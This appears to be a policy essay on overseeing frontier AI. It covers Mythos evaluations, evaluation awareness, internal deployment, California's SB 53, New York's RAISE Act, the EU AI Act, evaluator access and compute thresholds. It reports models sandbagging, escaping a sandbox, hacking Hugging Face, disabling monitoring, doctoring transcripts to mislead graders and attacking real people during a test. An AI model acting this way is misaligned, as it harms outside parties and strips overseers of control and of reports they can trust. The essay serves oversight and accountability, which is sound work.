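For known weapons, Anthropic now relies on Fable's safeguards and on limiting who can use Mythos. In effect, it now claims that criminals can't get the model's help, rather than that the model can't help. The new claim is also about an absence, but outsiders can test Fable's safeguards because Fable is on sale. They can't do this for an unreleased model, and company staff may be using that model without those safeguards.

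According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic has since February 2026 put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can include evidence that a single score would miss, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to predict what would change the company's conclusions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher biology threshold but wanted to know what number would have put it above. In one exercise, teams worked on scientific problems with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant trouble with the software around the model, so the model may be more useful than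 these results suggest.

Other companies seem to be no clearer about their limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies. None scored as high as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. A company that sets its threshold after seeing its model's test score can always set it slightly above that score. A company could avoid this suspicion by publishing the threshold before the test, or a cryptographic fingerprint of it if the details are sensitive.

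Outside testers help, though they often depend on the company they are assessing. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, but based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it knew of earlier models. METR thought the later Mythos 5.2 was "unlikely" to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain about this. Anthropic could review and edit both of METR's summaries before METR approved the final text. A company can also choose its testers. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had, for the first time, been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

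Even willing testers may run out of hard enough tests. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. With a range that wide, METR could say with some confidence that the model was very capable, but much less about the limits of its abilities.

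### Models that notice the test

All of these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can, so deliberate underperformance, often called *sandbagging*, would undermine them. A model might fail on purpose because it had learned that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions or retraining, or because its training had made it reluctant to help with such tasks. Its 60 failures would then all have the same cause, and the 5% upper bound would apply only to how often it succeeds while sandbagging, whatever its true ability.

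To underperform only in tests, a model has to recognize them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it deceives its users. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so the 96% is a serious problem for that kind of evidence. It matters less for tests of ability, because a long list of biology questions is obviously a test, and a student who knows she is sitting an exam usually tries harder. But a company still can't defend a low score by assuming that the model didn't know about the test, and it needs separate evidence that the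 model tried. The finding doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 hid an ability, or even that it was sure it was in a test.

Anthropic comes closer to measuring the problem by examining its models' internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, its investigators found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a concrete choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed. The measure also doesn't distinguish between a model that works harder when it notices a test and one that holds back.

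Even experts with good access can disagree about whether a model's awareness of being tested has changed its behavior. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the tests.

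A model that knows it is being tested may fail on purpose, which weakens evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. This awareness weakens evidence that a model is dangerous much less, since a model can't fake breaking a cipher. Something similar holds for bad behavior. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which the model attacked real people during a test, and found that it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model thinks the setting is artificial.

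Testers can look for sandbagging, or deliberate failure, in a model's written reasoning, where the model may mention its plan. This check is getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are declining, some faster than they had expected. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this could probably also decide to fail a test without writing that down.

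To check whether a low score reflects a real lack of ability, testers can compare the model's results on dangerous tasks with its results on harmless ones that need the same skills. If a model can fix nearly every faulty experiment with yeast but almost none with a dangerous virus, testers should suspect that it is holding back or refusing. They can also fine-tune the model on a few correct answers. A model that already has the knowledge should improve after far fewer examples than one that has to learn it. Neither check is conclusive, and both require more access than most outsiders get.

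Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report acknowledges that these abilities could be stronger than Anthropic believes and that its models may notice tests more often than the company can detect.

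## What can overseers learn about models used only inside a company?

A company's tests can miss behavior that appears only once people put a model to work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a period of limited, monitored internal use of the model that disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's evaluations had not caught, so the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that reviews whole runs instead of single actions.

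In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions told entrants to use GitHub. So the model spent an hour finding a way out of its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method. The public couldn't use the model, but it still influenced outside research. Six later record-setting entries cited its method, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

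OpenAI replayed some of the failures with its new safeguards, which caught considerably more of them. It judged the rest to be low in severity, including one in which the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. An outside overseer might have rated the severity of that failure differently.

### Why release is too late

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it. Staff can use such a model for research and coding before the company publishes any document about it, and some models are never released to the public. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered the model behind most of the attack, which was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release,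 according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

A company may not know what its own models are doing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was unaware of its agents' attack while it was happening. On July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards by its long-running model since restoring access. It announced the break-in the next day. Both statements can be true, because the first was about staff use of one model and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test. But someone who read only the first would have badly overestimated OpenAI's control over its internal models.

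Release documents may also come to cover less of what companies can do. Mills reported in November that people at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some sources also said that the most advanced internal models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check which models they meant or how often this happened. But an Anthropic spokesperson replied publicly that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," which supports the case for oversight without relying on the anonymous sources.

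### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the state's main law on these models. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but it defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so a model that only staff use needs no such report. Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate a model doesn't count as deployment, so a company can't claim that inviting testers would require it to publish a report.

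Other parts of SB 53 do cover internal use. They apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a compute threshold. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The company has to explain how it reviews the risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", how it secures unreleased weights, and what it does about models that might get around oversight. The framework describes procedures and needn't mention any particular hidden model.

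Every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risks from using its own frontier models internally. It can set another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing. The company does the assessment and writes the summary, and the law doesn't require either to include test scores, the number of staff using the model, or what they use it for. The public can't see the summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests and requires the office to show them only to people who need to know.

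SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The break-in at Hugging Face did neither. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the break-in and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake.

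A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count as a critical safety incident, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. In October, OpenAI reported that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This seems close to the legal definition, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the agents deceived anyone or how much the risk rose. The public has no right to know whether OpenAI filed a report. From 2027, the office will publish anonymized information about critical safety incidents each year, but SB 53 doesn't require it to publish even totals for the assessments of internal use.

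Employees can fill some of the gaps in what overseers know. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect them if they talk to a reporter, which may be one reason Mills's sources stayed anonymous. Engineers who don't work on safety have to rely on older whistleblower laws.

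### Enforcement in California

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53's reporting rules, for at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the internal-use rules cover, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. A company can also be liable for breaking its own framework or making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which gives its public promises some legal weight. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, argued in September that OpenAI may have broken the law by not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including ones for loss of control.

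OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California was still working out how to implement the law in November, when the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on the choices the state faced.

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues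 OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two counts may use different dates or definitions, but if they are comparable, OpenAI had disclosed no more than a third of the incidents.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of the incidents, and that it answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has published detailed reports and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. The complaint presents one side's claims at the start of a case. But if the allegation about the subpoenas is right, a company's short quarterly summary about itself is unlikely to reveal much to a regulator that the company would rather hide.

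### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will add a second regulator on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. Every three months, large developers will have to send a new state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, much as in California, according to the same note. Their published frameworks must also cover this risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

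The new office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which gets broad powers to write and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The department could use those powers to specify what a summary must contain, which would make the filings much more useful. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

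The European Union's AI Act puts heavier duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required them to test these models adversarially, assess systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories agree to assess each model's risks at points during development and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on those risks before placing the model on the market.

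A company could argue that none of this applies to a model it doesn't sell. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before then. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came mostly from a research prototype in a test, so the exemption seems to fit them well.

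The best reply is that Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. This argument is stronger for a model that the company later sells than for a prototype it never sells. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, also exempts a company's purely internal use of its own models only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot might fail the first condition. The Hugging Face agents might fail the second, since Xinhua reports that the intruders accessed five customer datasets. But recitals only guide how courts read a law, so a company could still win by relying on the plain words of Article 2(8).

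### What access evaluators need

All of these laws rely heavily on companies to describe their own models. Outside evaluators can check these descriptions, but how much they learn depends on what the company lets them do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed, and groups the first two into three levels.

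| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | *Black-box*: send prompts and read the output, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | *Grey-box*: also see some internals, such as the probability the model gave each word | Substantial | Models with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | *White-box*: see all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | Very large jumps, or cases where a release depends on the result |

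The information evaluators get might include the training data, the company's own test results and details of the safeguards. The time they get can range from none before release to more than 20 business days. The EU's Code of Practice says only that evaluators should have "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels of access partly to define that word.

More access mainly reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability. An evaluator who can only use the public product has to work around its safeguards, and caps on prompts may leave too little data for a firm conclusion. More access also creates risks for the company. Someone who sees word probabilities may be able to work out the model's size, and an evaluator who works for several companies could carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures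 that are routine in other industries, such as temporary accounts, audit logs and supervised reading rooms.

The levels describe tests of what a model can do, so even AL3 would leave out much of what an overseer of internal deployment needs to know. An evaluator could examine every parameter of a model without learning that it had been rewriting the company's training code. To find that out, the evaluator needs records of how staff use the model.

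### What evaluators get

Companies have often given evaluators very little time. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release but later tested a pre-release Mythos 5.2. The company decides who gets access, so it can withhold access to one model and grant it for the next.

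In September 2026, OpenAI offered to let outside groups assess its models during training, not just before launch. This could be an improvement, because evaluators might find a dangerous ability before hundreds of employees start using the model. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms for access. It was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, among others. Ten days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. In the later announcement, OpenAI said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work.

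Anthropic said it would embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture and pay the firm at least $1 billion over five years. Constantin points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. With that much at stake, Accenture has strong reasons not to upset Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem and wrote that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't yet exist.

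### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed outside look at a hidden model so far came after something had gone wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They wanted to know what the agents had done and why, whether the agents had worked together, and whether they had tried to hide what they did. The investigators took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

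| What the investigators needed | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files |
| Transcripts with the agents' reasoning | About 285 at first, and about 1,300 in the end |
| The time of each action | Start and end times for each run, plus exact times for 20 actions |
| The main model, to run experiments on | No access; OpenAI said it had also closed the model to its own researchers |
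| Other records on OpenAI's systems | No direct access, but more data on request |
| Explanations from staff | Conversations with nine researchers |

One visit is not enough to get the transcripts an investigation needs. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit for METR and chose the first set of transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it a much broader set. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. A regulator could use the same method on any company's records, since it doesn't rely on the company's word for what they contain.

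The agents had also tampered with some of the records. They believed that a grader would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to make the transcripts misleading. About 7% of the transcripts that METR studied contained actions disguised in this way. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. An escrow system that protects records only after a run has ended would preserve any false entries made during the run. Companies therefore need to use systems that the agents can't reach to log what the agents do.

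The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading because there was too much material for anyone to read in full. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and reading one of five million tokens would take a person about 250 hours at 250 words a minute. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that the model made errors and was often biased in favor of the agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. A future investigation should use models from several companies, preferably ones that took no part in the incident.

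OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence came from the final week of that period. It left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had seven agreed questions and could not examine whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. A regulator would most want to know these things before letting the company continue.

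OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the terms of the arrangement. METR wrote that it had noted in the report every removal that was important to its conclusions. One noted removal was some of the context about how the main model had been trained and used. This context may be a legitimate trade secret, but it is similar to what an overseer of internal deployment needs. METR admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stood by its conclusions.

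Several readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong thought the team was too small and its questions too narrow. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite METR back. That goes a little too far, since METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and a long list of its own report's weaknesses. But the reader was right that a company shouldn't control the investigation of its own accident. The reader also wanted the kind of access that US crash investigators have. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for deeper, ideally independent, investigations of the worst ones.

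### Records that would help an overseer decide

An overseer needs information early enough to act on it, and which records it needs depends on the action. It might demand better security, order outside tests, or warn the people whose systems a model could attack.

To notice a jump in ability, a regulator needs results from the same tests, run with the same tools and budget on each major internal version and reported in enough detail to meet a standard such as STREAM. The results also have to arrive quickly. In September, OpenAI published its solution to Navier–Stokes 11 days after it began training a new model. A quarterly summary could have reached California long after publication. A better rule would require a report within a few days whenever a new version beats the company's previous best by a margin set in advance, and keep the regular summaries as a backup.

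Test scores are of little use for judging how much a model contributes to AI research, because a company may barely use a brilliant model or run thousands of experiments a day with a mediocre one. The regulator should instead ask how much computing power the company gives to research agents, how many training runs they start, how much of their code a person reviews, and whether they can change the systems that monitor them. The last question matters most for safety, because an agent that can switch off its monitor can make every other record unreliable. The answers about computing power and training runs help predict how soon the next jump in capability will come.

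*To measure the gap between internal and public models*, the company should run its strongest model of each kind on the same tests, on the same date and with the same budget. It should also say whether it plans to release the internal model. If so, banks and hospitals can use the gap to estimate what capabilities attackers may soon have. If not, the regulator knows that no release document will describe the model.

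A simple register would help with all three. For each strong internal model, the company would list when staff began using it, how many people and agents have access, what tools it has, its best test results and any incidents. A well-managed company should already know all of this. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't explicitly require such a list, but a company could include one in its summaries. The regulator could compare the register with a random sample of the company's logs to look for models the company had deliberately left off.

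### What can stay confidential

A regulator doesn't have to publish everything it receives. Model weights, training methods, unfixed security flaws and the questions in a biological weapons test should stay secret, and so should most transcripts. Companies will also be more candid if they know rivals won't read their filings. California's law makes sense to the extent that it keeps this material confidential.

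But secrecy causes problems even if the regulator is honest and competent. Outsiders found the mistake in OpenAI's First Proof answers and the false claim about ten Erdős problems because anyone could check them. Only a few officials can catch a similar mistake in a confidential filing, and California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The public also can't tell whether the regulator acted on a warning. Other companies can't prepare for an attack by a model they don't know exists, and Hugging Face was in that position in July.

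Much of this loss is avoidable. A regulator could publish the date of each filing, the number of internal models it covers, and whether any of them is much stronger than the company's public models, without revealing how the company built them. It could release fuller summaries once the company has fixed the flaws or replaced the model. SB 53 already requires a company that redacts a published document to describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and to keep the original for five years. California could apply the same rule to published versions of the internal-use summaries.

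Companies have little reason to delay publishing incident counts. An attacker or competitor would gain little from learning that OpenAI had lost control of its agents 80 times instead of 27, but a company deciding whether to give those agents access to its network would probably want to know.

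## Do compute thresholds still work when the strongest models are hidden?

Someone has to decide which models a regulator should examine before it can ask for records about them. The European Union's evaluation unit had only 36 staff days before the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Both the EU and California use a *compute threshold* to select models, which is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. They measure compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

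A company has to reserve chips for a large training run, so it can estimate the run's compute before there is a model to test. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should therefore use compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study, not to determine whether they are dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission that Heim co-wrote, adds that cloud providers could check the compute figure without learning a developer's secrets. A threshold also excludes most small developers, because large runs are expensive. The study cites an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $7 million.

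False alarms are tolerable in a filter like this, because later tests will clear a harmless model. Misses are worse, because a dangerous model below the compute threshold may never be tested.

### What the two laws count

The EU's compute threshold comes from Article 51 of the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute toward it. California's threshold is part of SB 53's definition of a frontier model, which Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets out.

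| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | Compute that improves the model's abilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private training data | The original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification |
| What crossing it triggers | A presumption of "high impact capabilities", with duties to notify the Commission, test the model, manage its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Status as a "frontier model", with reporting duties that are heavier for companies with more than $500 million in revenue |

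A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's compute threshold, and it may learn this before training begins. It can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but not that its safeguards make the model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

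The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They exclude compute used for evaluations and for experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. They also exclude compute used to train a *reward model*, which scores another model's answers during training, or a *parent model*, whose abilities the company passes on to a smaller model in a process called *distillation*.

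### A worked example

For many language models, the Commission suggests a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to adjust its parameters afterwards. Some models use only part of themselves for each token, so Erben and colleagues count only the *active* parameters. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need

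6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the EU's line and well below California's. Suppose the company then uses another 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The total rises to 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above California's line.

More than four-fifths of the compute in this example goes to reinforcement learning. That would have been unusual in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek had put only about 20% of the compute for its R1 model into training after the main run. DeepSeek was the only developer of such models that had shared details of this split, as Erben and colleagues noted, so outsiders can't say how typical the example would be today.

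The result also depends on which parts of reinforcement learning count. Suppose 80% of that compute goes to generating the model's attempts and 20% to adjusting the model. A company that counted only the adjustments would report 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay below California's threshold. The Commission has largely closed this gap in the EU by counting the compute used to generate private training data, even data the company discards. SB 53's definition includes "reinforcement learning" without specifying which parts count. The natural reading includes the attempts, but a company slightly over the threshold would have a reason to count only the adjustments.

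Even an honest count is imprecise. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. With that margin, if a company estimated 1.03 × 10²⁶, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶, so the company couldn't be sure whether it had crossed California's threshold.

The rule about distillation matters most for hidden models. Suppose the company keeps the model from the example for its own use and has it write 10 trillion tokens of training text for a public model with 30 billion active parameters. Writing the text takes about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the public model takes 1.8 × 10²⁴, so the public model's total is 5.8 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold. That total doesn't include the 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP that went into the hidden model. If the company never sells the hidden model, it can argue that the AI Act doesn't cover it.

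The public model would probably be weaker than its parent, so it may be reasonable to regulate it more lightly. But the EU might then not be notified of either model, including the parent, which used 18 times as much compute. California's definition doesn't depend on whether a model is for sale, so the parent would still be a frontier model there.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

Most developers don't report training compute, so outsiders have to work it out. Epoch AI keeps a database of models and their estimated compute, and Erben and colleagues, who include Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla, describe the two usual methods. One is the formula above, for which an outsider needs the model's size and the amount of training data. The other uses the hardware:

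training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved

Training compute is easy to estimate for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published so much about the model. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. These estimates are also consistent with the hardware. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the chips would have needed about 67 days, which is within the two to four months that large training runs usually take.

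When a company publishes less, outsiders have to guess some of the inputs to their compute estimates. Erben and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the two estimation methods usually agreed even with guessed inputs, and differed by at most a factor of two. That is precise enough to show that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but not that a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ is. The two methods can also agree and both be wrong, for example if an outsider uses the same false rumor about the length of a training run in both.

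The uncertainty is large across the industry. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that figure and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. More than a third of the 327 candidates were therefore uncertain.

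If a closed model is on sale, its price and speed give outsiders some idea of its size, because a larger model usually costs more to run and generates text more slowly. Outsiders can't estimate an unreleased model's size this way because it has no price or public speed, and sometimes no name.

Outsiders have little evidence for estimating how much compute OpenAI used to train its Navier–Stokes model. OpenAI published the proof 11 days after it began training the model. Suppose it used between 100,000 and 500,000 chips as fast as an H100, at 20% to 60% of their peak speed. Eleven days of training would then take between 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. California's threshold falls within this 15-fold range. OpenAI may also have started from a model it had already trained, and that earlier compute would count too. The chip numbers are guesses, and newer chips are faster, so the real range is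 wider.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could also estimate training compute from test scores, since more training compute usually means better scores. A model that scored unusually well for its reported compute would warrant investigation. But extra inference compute can also raise scores.

### Ability that training compute misses

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute. Multiplying a model's inference compute by ten often improves its results about as much as multiplying its pre-training compute by three to ten. Ord takes a value of 0.7 within this range:

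gain, in powers of ten of training ≈ 0.7 × extra inference, in powers of ten

Suppose a company announces that a hidden model performs as well as expected for 10²⁷ FLOP of training. If the model used an ordinary amount of inference, its training compute probably was about that much, far above both thresholds. If it used 10,000 times the ordinary amount, the rule implies only about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, far below both. An outsider who sees only the result can't tell which case applies.

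Ord warns against relying on the rule too much. Many ways of using extra inference reach a plateau, beyond which more computation doesn't help, though companies have been raising these plateaus. OpenAI had already shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Extra inference also helps most with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. So a proof by a hidden model may be weak evidence of its training compute or its skill at giving advice. It is more worrying as a sign of hacking ability, since attacks are also easy to check.

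Better training methods also weaken the link between compute and ability, because they let a company reach the same level with less compute each year. A company that keeps its methods secret may be a year ahead of what outsiders consider possible. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists three other ways to stay under a threshold without extra inference: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an already trained model.

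*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference compute in any measure of performance, because developers can trade it for training compute. Simply adding the two would change the total very little, though. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens during the Navier–Stokes effort. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 200 billion active parameters would need about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to write them, less than 1% of the training compute in the example above. Even a model 25 times as large would need only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These estimates leave out the compute needed to reread long texts, which could be considerable. Counting inference might therefore not have put a model over either threshold, even for the year's most compute-intensive mathematical result.

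Adding up every customer's inference would give a much larger number, but it would mostly measure a model's popularity. A useful rule would have to look at how much inference goes into a single task. Ord objects that such a threshold would depend on what people do with a model, whereas current laws are meant to identify dangerous models regardless of who uses them.

Such a rule would also be hard to apply to agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and that the relationship varies with the task and the model. One agent can also store a partial result for another to use later. For example, OpenAI's staff gave the Navier–Stokes agents a solution to the Euler problem that other agents had found. Anyone counting the compute behind the final proof would have to decide whether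 to include the agents that solved the Euler problem, and perhaps those that tried and failed.

Ord suggests a simpler fix with two thresholds. One would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a much lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, would cover models whose training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. The lower threshold would cover the hypothetical model with 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But most strong models now get that kind of training, so in practice the lower threshold would usually apply, and it would cover far more models than 36 people could examine.

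### Too high or too low?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. She called fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between a model's compute and its danger is poorly understood and changing fast (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). She also saw no clear scientific reason to set the threshold at either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

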